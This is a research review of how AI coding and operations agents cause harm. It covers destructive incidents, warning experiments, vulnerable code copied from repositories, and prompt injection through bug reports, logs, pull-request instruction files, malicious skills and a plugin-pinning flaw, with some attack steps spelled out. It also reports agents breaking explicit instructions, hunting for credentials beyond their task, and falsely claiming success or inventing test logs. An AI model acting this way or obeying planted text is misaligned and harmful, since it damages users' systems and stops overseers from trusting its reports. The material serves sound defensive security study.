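| A neutral note after each tool output, as long as the full warning | 83% to 98% |
| A note that gives the hazard only | 58% to 82% |
| A note that gives the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |
| The rule restated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A safe way to do the task, available but not mentioned | 67% to 100% |
| The safe way named in the task | 17% to 60% |

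The neutral note is included to show that extra text alone doesn't help. In the Replit replication, the full warning said that the tests drop the production database. Warnings that stated the consequence in this way cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of harm to one session in 40, while the rate was 58% with a note that left the consequence out. The model apparently either didn't reliably infer the consequence from the fact alone or gave it too little weight.

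Restating the rule had much less effect, possibly because a rule against changes doesn't help an agent that treats running the tests as harmless. Removing time pressure and similar demands from the task helped the two OpenAI models most and brought GPT-5.6 Sol down to 16%.

A team can only write warnings about hazards it knows about, and it can often remove those hazards instead. Warnings are most useful where a hazard has to stay, for example where an old system shares its database.

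The researchers also looked for causes in individual sessions. They cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, five times with the context unchanged and five times after each single edit. An edit counted as removing a cause if it at least halved the rate of harm, the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, and a neutral note did not do the same. With only five repeats per version, an edit could meet this test only if harm fell from five in five to none in five.

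At least one edit worked in 118 of the 208 sessions. In 94 of those 118, the task had asked for or pressed for the harmful step, or the agent had not seen the hazard. In another 42 sessions, no edit worked, not even a warning right before the harmful step, and 37 of these sessions came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Only 14 sessions were slips that the model seldom repeated. The other 34 fit none of these descriptions.

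The fact that a warning helped suggests that the agents had not noticed the hazard. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It found that in 64 of them the agent had read output that showed the hazard, such as a list of empty placeholder files, before acting. In none of the 164 did it find that the agent had named the hazard before acting. So at least some of these agents had the evidence but failed to recognise what it meant.

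### Codex CLI and Claude Code in the same tests

Most of the experiments used a simple harness that the researchers wrote, and commercial products might behave differently. Wang and colleagues therefore tested two commercial products on ten recreated destructive incidents, three times each, with approval prompts switched off. Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.6.

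Both products avoided harm in nine of the ten incidents. The exception was the iCloud case, in which both lost the user's files every time. In the Replit replication, they stopped to ask for permission because of the code freeze. They also destroyed nothing in the rebuilt Terraform deletion, or in an incident where the original agent had deleted and recreated an environment, as Kiro reportedly did. One product completed 22 of the 30 control tasks and the other completed 20, so inaction alone does not explain why they avoided harm.

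This is good evidence that such agents do not destroy things whenever they get the chance. The products may have contributed little to this result, because the same two models did almost as well in the researchers' harness, where they caused harm in three and four of 30 sessions, compared with three of 30 for each product. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in four of the ten incidents in that harness.

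The samples are also small. Seeing no harm in 27 sessions is compatible with an average harm rate of up to about 12%, and seeing none in three sessions of one incident with a rate of up to 56%. The rebuilt sessions also start without the earlier conversation and tool outputs, which reports of real deletions seldom include. Wang and colleagues blame this missing context for their failure to reproduce other versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions with any model. An agent several hours into a difficult job may well act differently from one that has just started.

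### How serious the failures are in everyday use

The 547 failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed on GitHub also come from everyday work. They rated 176 as high severity, meaning that recovery took extensive manual work, and 150 as critical, meaning that the harm was immediate and irreversible. Together these make up 60% of the failures. The most common types were violations of explicit instructions (40%), destructive operations (24%) and bypassing of access controls (18%), and one incident can belong to several types.

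In one report, a developer asked Claude to add code to a live service without modifying anything that already existed. Claude changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. In another, an agent debugging an authorisation error searched the developer's machine for credentials without being asked to. It found production secrets in a file and put them in a network request, which exposed them in an outside service's logs.

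Bug fixing and setup or configuration account for over 65% of the incidents. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk of catastrophic failure rises with the agent's freedom to change its environment. That is plausible, but their data can't establish it, as they concede. Developers may use agents more often for these tasks. Also, most of the reports they cite concern Claude Code, which has a busy public issue tracker.

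Damage was much less severe in a study of ordinary sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions that developers had made public, and used a model to find episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Of 16,118 such episodes, 90.5% led only to lost effort or trust, and 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse.

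The gap between 60% and 0.07% arises mostly because people file public reports when something has gone badly wrong, whereas the session logs also capture small annoyances. The logs are therefore the better guide to frequency. They suggest roughly one hard-to-reverse case per 1,900 sessions, so a company that runs 10,000 sessions a month might expect about five a month.

That estimate is rough and could be too low. The logs include only damage that a developer noticed and mentioned during the session, so they miss damage that surfaced later. The model's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample of 100, and a few labeling errors among the 16,118 episodes could multiply the count of 11. Developers who publish their logs may also differ from company teams.

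Of the 11 severe cases, four affected the state of the project, such as its version history, and five reached external systems. Among all damaging episodes, 7.8% of those in terminal sessions reached external systems, compared with 1.6% of those in code editors. An operations agent works on external systems most of the time, so these figures probably understate its risk.

### Misreported work

Damage gets worse when nobody knows about it. Railway lets owners reverse a deletion within 48 hours, but this helps only if they learn of the deletion in time, and agents are often poor at telling owners what went wrong. In 23% of the episodes Tang and colleagues found, the agent had misreported its work, typically by falsely claiming that a feature worked or a deployment had succeeded.

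The same problem appeared in the rebuilt incidents, where Wang and colleagues counted 136 harmful sessions by Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 77 of them, the model's closing report omitted or denied the harm. The same was true of 18 of GPT-5.6 Luna's 49 harmful sessions. These omissions and denials need not be deliberate. An agent that never recognised the iCloud placeholders would naturally report that it had reorganised the documents.

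After the agent in the GitHub report changed the configuration file against instructions, it claimed to have reverted the change, although the modifications remained. Al Hasan and Biswas count 86 incidents with unsupported claims of this sort, and 53 in which the agent produced false evidence, such as an invented test log. They call the first group "deception", but say they use the word to describe the output, not the model's intentions.

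Tang and colleagues found that failures per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, while misreporting made up a growing share of failures. The increase in share is not statistically significant when terminal and editor sessions are analyzed separately. It may partly reflect the growing number of terminal sessions, where misreporting is more common.

Even an honest report may come too late, because errors can stay hidden. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed benchmark runs by terminal agents. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. Half had passed the point of recovery by about step 12, and half showed visible evidence of the error by about step 16. These agents failed to complete a task but did not necessarily damage anything, and they used older models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. But if harmful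 sessions unfold in the same order, a supervisor who waits for a visible sign of trouble will often intervene too late.

### Vulnerabilities copied from existing code

An agent can also do harm by writing code that works but contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The damage may come months later. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents reproduce such flaws from the surrounding code.

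Their method resembles that of ROGUE-AI, in that the task stays the same and only the surroundings change. They score a piece of code as a success if it works and the tests find no vulnerability in it. The effect of the surroundings is then

pass(R⁺) − pass(R⁻),

where pass is the share of successes, R⁺ is a repository whose related code is secure, and R⁻ is the same repository with insecure related code.

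In 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects, the researchers removed code at the site of a known memory-safety flaw and asked the agent to write it again. In one task of each pair, similar code elsewhere in the project was less secure. Agents wrote secure implementations 35.4% less often on average with the less secure code. The drop was up to 49% for some agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the problem is not confined to older models.

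The effect was much smaller in 96 tasks that asked for a new web application in a repository that already contained others. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of correct and secure new applications was 3.4% lower on average than in a repository with no other applications. The agents did not need the existing code for these tasks, whereas code added in the middle of a C project has to fit the code around it. There are also few C and C++ tasks, and all of them are set at places where a programmer had already made a mistake, so the larger figure is not an average for all code.

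Secure neighbours, by contrast, made the new applications safer. Telling the agent to follow the existing style increased the copying, and telling it to be careful about security reduced the copying without stopping it.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain the code, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had based it on code elsewhere in the project. An agent's explanation of its own choices is weak evidence, as it was at PocketOS, but the controlled comparison supports these explanations.

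A separate review step therefore looks worthwhile, though it would still miss about three flaws in ten. These figures also don't measure how often an agent would flag safe code as flawed. Repairing the existing flaws helps more directly, because later agents can't copy flaws that have been removed.

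## How text written by outsiders can redirect an agent

An outsider can make an agent cause the same kinds of damage without breaking into anything, by writing text that the agent will read during its normal work, phrased so that the model treats it as an instruction. This is called prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the text comes from material the agent looks up rather than from its user. The indirect form is the main concern for coding and operations agents, because their users normally don't want to attack their own systems.

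### How an injection works

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) found a prompt-injection attempt against Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The attempt was in the project's public GitHub repository, where AI agents help sort incoming bug reports.

1. An outsider writes the text. In July 2026 someone opened a bug report about API keys that contain special characters. The report also held a comment that GitHub's website does not display. It addressed the agent that looks for duplicate reports, and told it to copy the project's access token to a place from which a later step could publish it.
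2. The agent reads the text. Most agents receive the raw version of a report, so the hidden comment reaches the model together with the visible part.
3. The model takes the text for an instruction. The maintainers' instructions and the stranger's report arrive as one sequence of text, and the model has no reliable way to tell which parts carry authority.
4. The harness acts. The model's tool call looks like any other, so the harness runs it with the project's credentials.

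The hidden comment is evidence of an attempt and doesn't show whether the agent obeyed.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the underlying problem as an authority mismatch, in which an outside source influences the agent without the right to direct it. The agent becomes a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example from Tymshare. Hardy's remedy would have attached the user's permissions to the file name, which was possible because the name came from an identifiable user. This is harder to do for an agent, because a model's tool call may draw on everything in the context window and nothing in the call records which text prompted it.

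### Where agents read outsiders' text

| Channel | Who can write there | Which agents read it |
|---|---|---|
| Issues (bug reports and requests) and comments | Anyone with an account, if the repository is public | Agents that sort issues or fix bugs |
| Pull requests, including the proposed code | Any contributor | Review agents and pipeline agents |
| Documentation of an outside library | The library's maintainers | Coding agents of everyone who uses the library |
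| Web pages | The site's owner, and often its visitors | Coding agents looking up an error or a method |
| Build output | Contributors and authors of the packages in use | Coding and pipeline agents |
| Application logs | Anyone whose request causes an error | Operations agents |
| Alerts | Anyone who can cause enough errors | Operations agents that start when an alert fires |
| Tickets and chat | Employees, and customers where the system admits them | Operations agents |

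Logs are the least obvious way for an outsider's text to reach an agent, because a company's own software writes them, but applications often record the input that caused an error. According to *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), the text an attacker can choose in security logs includes the requested web address, the browser's user-agent string and the username in a failed login.

Some coding agents also keep notes between sessions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to its memory and later recalled them on other websites. The instructions would have stayed in memory even if the page had been taken down.

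Attacks of this kind are still rare on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that people can't see but agents receive. They found 2,281 hidden passages addressed to AI systems. Of these, 43 were attacks, or about one for every 3.3 million items searched. More than half of the attacks targeted agents that maintainers used to sort, review or test contributions. One in five attacks named the agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently studied the project's workflow.

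The count covers only hidden text, so it misses instructions that an attacker puts in plain view, perhaps in a long report that nobody reads closely. Nakibly and Babo tried searching one month of GitHub data for typical prompt-injection phrases, but 116 of the 123 matches were false alarms, many from people discussing such attacks.

About two thirds of the hidden passages came from projects coordinating their own agents, for example by leaving a note that one agent has claimed a task. Anyone who can comment can imitate such a note. In ten projects, the notes recorded approvals or bypassed checks, so imitating them would be especially useful to an attacker.

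Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models acting as the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. After the researchers removed the hidden comments from the text, no model carried out any of the attacks.

### Attacks through logs and alerts

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, August 2025) was the first security study of operations agents. It showed that an outsider with no account and no knowledge of a company's internal systems could steer the company's agent through the telemetry (logs, measurements and request records) that it uses to diagnose faults.

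An attacker sends failing requests to a public website and includes a false explanation of the fault in them. The application logs the failures along with the attacker's text. The rise in errors triggers an alert, which starts the agent, and the agent reads the logs to find the cause. It finds a plausible diagnosis and a suggested fix, such as reverting a program to an older version with a known vulnerability. The attacker doesn't have to tell the agent to abandon its task, because the harmful step looks like the way to complete it.

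Pasquini and colleagues tested two agent designs, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three demonstration applications. In each trial, the attacker aimed to add a malicious software source, bring back a vulnerable version, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran every combination five times, for a total of 180 trials, and the agents chose the attacker's repair in 90% of them. The rate was lowest, at 82%, for a hotel booking application whose records distorted the planted text.

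A trial counted as a success if the agent's answer matched the attacker's repair. The 90% success rate therefore measures the agents' decisions. If a company has a person carry out repairs, that person could still refuse. The study also assumed that defenders did not expect the attack. It is still good evidence that text written by outsiders can redirect an agent, but it is a poor guide to how current models behave because both models it tested are now old.

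Later measurements differ widely between models. In *LogJack*, Harsh Shah (2026) planted 32 attacks in cloud logs, error reports and build output, and tested each of eight models five times on every attack in April 2026. The test harness intercepted the models' commands, so none took effect.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran it when told only to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
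| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Telling the agent to report its findings without making repairs stopped nearly all the attacks on most models, but users then lose automatic repair, which is often the reason for installing the agent.

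Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one planted command as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data out, but it ran the rest, which would have changed a production setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text had probably influenced its diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no sign of this influence, since it ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs (18%) as on manipulated ones (15.6%). Shah wrote all the attacks by hand and did not revise them against the models that resisted, so a determined attacker might do better.

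Filters that look for malicious text gave mixed results. In Shah's test, Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts when they were taken out of the log format. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) found that adding a filter to a security agent raised the share of attacks caught from 25.0% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless log lines. But they built their 200 attacks from published collections of harmful requests, which stand out in a log far more than a false diagnosis does. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter would catch attacks that resemble ordinary repair advice.

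Pasquini and colleagues built a defense that removes the attacker's words before the agent can read them. Their tool looks for every log field that an outsider can fill and replaces its content with a neutral label such as "User#12". None of the original attacks succeeded against this defense, though an attacker could still use a field that the tool had missed. The method suits telemetry because log entries have a regular format and an agent seldom needs a visitor's exact words to find a fault. A coding agent can't use this method because it has to read a bug report to fix the bug.

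### Pipeline agents that read public contributions

Agents that review public contributions inside a CI/CD pipeline are the hardest to protect. Anyone can start such an agent without approval by opening a pull request, and the agent must then read what that person wrote. It holds a token for the repository, may have other secrets from the pipeline, and can post public comments, so an attacker could use text in the pull request to make it post the token or secrets in a comment.

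These agents are common. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) counted about 30,300 public workflow files that refer to Anthropic's agent for GitHub, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's. They tested eleven attacks on these three products and Cline by running real workflows in temporary repositories. At least one high-severity attack succeeded against each of the four products.

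The most effective route was the project's instruction file, which coding agents load as standing guidance from the project's owners. When a pipeline copies a pull request onto its machine for review, it also copies any instruction file that an outside contributor has added. The harness then presents that file to the model as guidance from the owners.

In a controlled comparison, Isbarov and colleagues put a request for Google's API key in the description of a pull request, and it failed in all five runs with each of three Gemini models. The same request succeeded in all five runs when it came from an instruction file.

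In another attack, which stole nothing, a code contribution contained a subtly flawed security check and an instruction file that told the reviewer to leave that kind of code to another team. Anthropic's agent followed the instruction and did not report the flaw. When the researchers left the file out, the agent reported the flaw.

Newer models resisted better, but not uniformly. Both instruction-file attacks that the researchers tried failed against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 but succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Five failed runs are weak evidence of safety, because an attack with a true success rate as high as 43% could still fail five times in a row. The theft of Google's key also depended on a setting that the researchers had changed. GitHub normally withholds a repository's secrets from workflows that outsiders start, but the researchers chose a trigger that provides those secrets.

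In live tests, 14 of 69 attack routes worked in real pipelines. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates an agent's tools, rated ten of those 14 as harmless, and two other simulators missed all 14. The simulators did not reproduce details such as where the pipeline stores its token. A pipeline may therefore have a serious weakness even if attacks rarely succeed in simulation.

Isbarov and colleagues tested nine attacks that arrived through pull requests, and all nine succeeded when the agent had no protection. A one-line setting that stops the pipeline from saving its token with the copied code reduced this to six, and the agent still completed all five ordinary reviews. When they also restricted the agent's tools and removed instruction files, two attacks still succeeded. They stopped those two only by refusing automated review to contributors outside a trusted list, and the agent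 then completed three of the five ordinary reviews. A project that depends on outside contributors would lose much of the benefit of automated review under that restriction.

### Willison's conditions and Meta's Rule of Two

In June 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, warned against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content to make the agent collect the private data and send it to them. Teams can check for this combination before an attack, and removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

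The public pipeline agent meets all three conditions, which explain the token thefts well but do not cover destructive actions. In the telemetry study, the attacker wanted the agent to install a vulnerable program or weaken a setting. The agent needed permission to change the system, but it did not have to read anything private or send anything to the attacker. The manipulated code review in *GitInject* also needed no secret, so the paper is too broad when it describes Willison's combination as the precondition for prompt injection attacks.

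*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated attack in which an email activates a malicious skill (an add-on that gives an agent instructions for a type of task), and the agent deletes the user's files. Blocking outgoing messages would not have prevented the deletion.

Meta published a broader test in October 2025 under the name "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

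- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work only under the supervision of a person or some other reliable check. The second and third properties are broader than Willison's conditions because they include sensitive systems and changes of state. An operations agent that reads logs and repairs production servers has all three properties, so the rule correctly flags the telemetry attack and most other cases in which an outsider causes destruction.

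An agent can pass the test and still contribute to harm. A review agent without secrets or access to sensitive systems may have only the first and third properties, because it reads strangers' code and posts comments. It can still approve flawed code that a maintainer merges because they trust the review. The test covers this case only if the team counts influence over a merge as access to a sensitive system.

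The rule also doesn't prevent accidents. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could reach a sensitive system and change it, but no outsider had planted any text, so a session like that has only two of the properties, which the rule allows. Preventing accidents is outside the rule's purpose, but this limit is important because few of the harms that people have reported outside tests involved injection.

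A team should also apply either test to the agent's effective authority, because a forgotten token in a readable file can give the agent the third property mid-session.

### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, compared current versions of Claude Code and Codex by running 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. Successful attacks would have caused harm such as data theft, financial fraud or the theft of login details. Anthropic commissioned the test and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

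| Product and mode | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | Anthropic's latest models, on average | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

Auto mode and Auto-review replace most permission prompts with an automatic check. The other two modes let the agent act without such checks.

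Most of the gap between the products appears even without those checks, so the models probably account for more of it than the approval systems do. Auto-review cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by more than two thirds, but the benefit of auto mode is too small to measure here. If the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and the difference between that and none could easily be chance.

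If the attempts are independent, a result of zero in 720 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5% for each model. They may not be independent, because ten runs of one scenario tend to turn out alike. If the ten runs always turned out alike, each model's result would in effect be zero in 72, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 5%.

The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the reported comparison. Anthropic points out that the attacks were therefore new to every tested model, and that Trajectory Labs did not share the scenarios with Anthropic. This makes the test fairer than one built on Anthropic's own examples. But nobody had refined the attacks against the newer Claude models or auto mode, so the zeros do not show how well these would resist attacks refined against them. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by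 the time Anthropic published the figures.

The scenarios used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built for both products, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. So the results are better evidence about injection through web pages than about injection through bug reports, instruction files or logs.

Tests with other attacks give much higher rates. Chen and colleagues report that attacks on Claude Code, the most resistant product in their comparison, succeeded more than 25% of the time. Their tests cover 14 fields of work and include malicious tools and skills as well as planted text. They also used older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an automated attacker that revised its attempts after each failure. They found that text planted in the agent's surroundings worked less often than malicious tools or skills, which may explain part of the difference from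 the Trajectory Labs figures.

### What a low success rate means over many attacks

A rate of 0.09% sounds negligible, but an attacker can try many times. If each attack succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack independently has a 0.09% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.9991¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 59%. That chance passes one half after 770 attacks at this success rate, after 12 at 5.83%, and after 4 at 19.03%.

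The 59% is a rough estimate, because two successes in 2,160 attempts are compatible with true success rates from about 0.01% to 0.33%. Over 1,000 attacks, the chance of at least one success could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 96%.

Here n is the number of attacks, not tasks. At the average rate of hidden attacks on GitHub, an agent that reads 10,000 public items a year would encounter one about every 330 years. But attackers do not choose targets at random, so a well-known project with a valuable token could face many attempts in a week.

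Repeated attempts are rarely independent. Suppose that one attack in about 1,100 always works on a certain model and the rest never do, so the average success rate is 0.09%. An attacker who tries 1,000 different attacks still has about a 59% chance of success, but one who repeats a single attack 1,000 times has only a 0.09% chance. Real attacks often behave somewhat like this. In the *GitInject* tests on GitHub, all five runs of each attack had the same outcome.

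The general case lies between these extremes. If attack i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the chance that a randomly chosen attack works at least once when repeated n times is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all the attacks. Applying the simple formula to the mean success rate gives an upper limit on this average, because each further try adds less for an attack that already works often.

Outcomes are also correlated across companies, because thousands of agents may run on the same model and harness. An attack that works on one agent may work on many others before the supplier can respond. An average rate doesn't show this risk, because it can be the same whether losses occur occasionally and separately or many occur on the same day.

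Adaptive attackers can raise p. In the telemetry study, ten standard injection texts all failed against one of the agents, even with several tries each, but false diagnoses tailored to the same application succeeded in 97% of trials. In the pipeline tests, moving a request from the description to an instruction file raised its success from zero out of five to five out of five. Defenders can lower p by fixing a weakness once they have seen it used.

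Defenders may see very little of an attacker's work. Anyone can buy access to the same model and harness, practise in private and send the target only the version that worked. The agent's owner would then face a single attack, and the average success rate from a fixed set of tests would be almost useless for predicting whether that attack would succeed.

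## How attackers use malicious add-ons and stolen agent access

Planted instructions work only if the model follows them. An attacker is more likely to succeed through something the user chooses to install, such as a skill or plugin, or by controlling a machine or account where an agent already runs.

### What each add-on contributes

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, for one type of task. A tool server offers functions that the agent can call, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An editor extension is an ordinary program that runs inside a code editor. A plugin bundles several parts together. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and the company behind Cursor published a shared format in August 2026 for plugins that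 contain skills and tool-server settings.

These add-ons gain the agent's authority at different moments, which determines whether the model has any chance to refuse.

| Add-on | When it gains authority | What the model can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | When the agent reads the instructions and acts on them | Each command it would have to request |
| Tool server | When the agent reads the tool descriptions, and again when it calls a tool | The call, but not what the server does with it |
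| Plugin | On installation or update for parts that start automatically, otherwise when the agent reads or calls a part | Only the parts that depend on the model |
| Editor extension | When the editor loads it after installation | Nothing |

A tool server on the user's own machine is also a program, so its code can act from the moment it starts.

Users typically consent only once, when they install an extension. Red Hat (2026) points out that the parts of a Claude Code plugin run without a sandbox and with all of the user's permissions. A skill can invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts a tool server, without the user agreeing to each step. The harness can't stop code inside an extension, because that code runs without a tool call.

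### Why models seldom refuse an installed component

A malicious component doesn't conflict with what the user asked for, whereas an instruction hidden in a bug report usually does, and a model may notice that conflict. If the user asks the agent to install a skill, following the skill's setup steps is the task. If the user asks the agent to send an email through a tool server, the agent can make a correct call while the server secretly adds a recipient.

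Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents and tested five models on them. All five caused harm far more often with untrusted components than with untrusted instructions, the category that includes prompt injection.

| Model | Harmful sessions, untrusted components | Harmful sessions, untrusted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 0% |
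| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 28% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with untrusted instructions, but that protection evidently doesn't extend to malicious components. In repeated tests, GPT-5.6 Luna ran a malicious skill's installer in 28 of 30 sessions and sent mail through the server with the hidden recipient in all 30. The control sessions for both cases produced no harm.

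The component figures come from only 13 replications. In two of them, a malicious server copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm, and the result reflects the server more than the model's judgement. The rates also apply only when the user has already chosen a bad component.

By the strictest count, few public skills are malicious. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. One attacker produced more than half of those 157 by imitating known brands, according to Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*. Trent also reports that the security company Snyk found at least one critical issue in 13.4% of the skills it examined. That figure is much higher partly because it includes careless flaws such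 as exposed passwords. Neither figure measures a user's risk, which depends on which skills people install.

### The August 2026 study of malicious skill files

Yang and colleagues tested how readily two coding agents accept malicious skills. They took 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library of attack techniques that security teams use for testing. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, producing 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a required setup step.

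The researchers placed one file at a time in a repository and asked the agent to build a simple web application there. The agents ran for up to two minutes with automatic approval of every action. Gemini CLI used Gemini 3 Flash, and Qwen Code, an open-source agent from Alibaba, used Qwen3-Coder-Plus.

Gemini CLI counted as exploited in 95.5% to 96.1% of its runs and Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%. The lower figures count runs that a majority of three judge models marked as exploited, and the higher ones add runs in which a fixed rule found a clear statement of intent that the majority had missed. The agents explicitly recognised the threat in 1.99% of the 5,629 completed runs. When the attacks failed, it was mostly because the agent overlooked the setup step. In 78% of the 843 runs that did not count as exploited, the agent never mentioned the step or mentioned it without committing to it.

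Qwen Code was more cautious than Gemini CLI about commands that send data to outsiders, with a rate of 38.5% compared with 95.5%.

A run counted as exploited if the agent said it would run the command. A separate check confirmed that the command was executed in only one of the 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and a restrictive sandbox. That may be right, but they also write that two minutes had been enough in preliminary runs for the agents to invoke or decline the setup step. The rates are therefore good evidence that the agents were willing to run the command, but they provide almost no evidence of damage.

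The Gemini CLI figure is more reliable than the Qwen Code figure. All three judges put the Gemini CLI rate between 87.8% and 96.9%, and a blind check by one of the researchers led to an estimate of 95.5%. For Qwen Code, the judges agreed no better than chance, with rates from 22.4% to 94.8%, and the human check gave 70.9%.

Yang and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound, because a real attacker could disguise a command more carefully. But their request also told the agents to review the available skills and "execute necessary steps non-interactively", which may have raised the rates. They used one task and one disguise, and did not test Claude Code or Codex, so the 96% rate cannot be generalized to all coding agents.

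### Approval by name and approval by content

If a model can't be relied on to refuse a malicious component, security depends more on the user's approval. An approval tied only to a tool's name remains valid after the tool's author changes what that name refers to. Wang and colleagues reproduced a 2025 flaw in Cursor that allowed such a change and compared two ways of recording the approval.

When tools were approved by name, 15 of 16 sessions ended in harm. None of the 16 sessions ended in harm when approval was tied to a hash of the tool's description (a short fingerprint calculated from the text) and checked at every call. The difference is far too large to be chance. The hash check worked because a changed description produces a different hash, so the check does not need to judge whether the new text is dangerous.

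A hash can't detect a tool that was already malicious when the user approved it. The hash in this test also covered only the tool's description, so a server could change its code without triggering the check. Plugins allow a stronger check because their files are on the user's machine, where the harness can hash all of them.

### The plugin-pinning flaw

Plugin marketplaces already had a safeguard of this kind, called SHA pinning. Git, the version-control system that most developers use, identifies each saved version of a project, called a commit, by a hash. A marketplace can review a plugin, record the hash of the reviewed commit, and have agents install exactly that version.

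On 17 September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit without checking that they had received it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* and later press reports describe the flaw in the first three agents as follows:

1. A marketplace reviews a harmless version of a plugin and records its hash.
2. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository gives a branch, which is a named line of development, the same name as that hash. The branch contains different code.
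3. The agent asks Git for the hash, and Git can supply the branch instead.
4. The agent reports that it installed the approved version, although the attacker's code is now on the disk.

Gemini CLI had a related weakness with the same result. Comparing the approved hash with the installed commit would have revealed the swap in all four agents.

Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains how the flaw could also affect people who had installed a plugin long before. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so once the marketplace pinned a newer version, the update could bring in the attacker's code without any action by the user.

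An attacker would first need control of a plugin's repository. AIR argues that this is realistic because a malicious skill it built as a test spread to more than 26,000 agents, and because the company found 925 skills whose repositories someone had taken over from their maintainers. Both counts are AIR's own, and the company sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were not affected.

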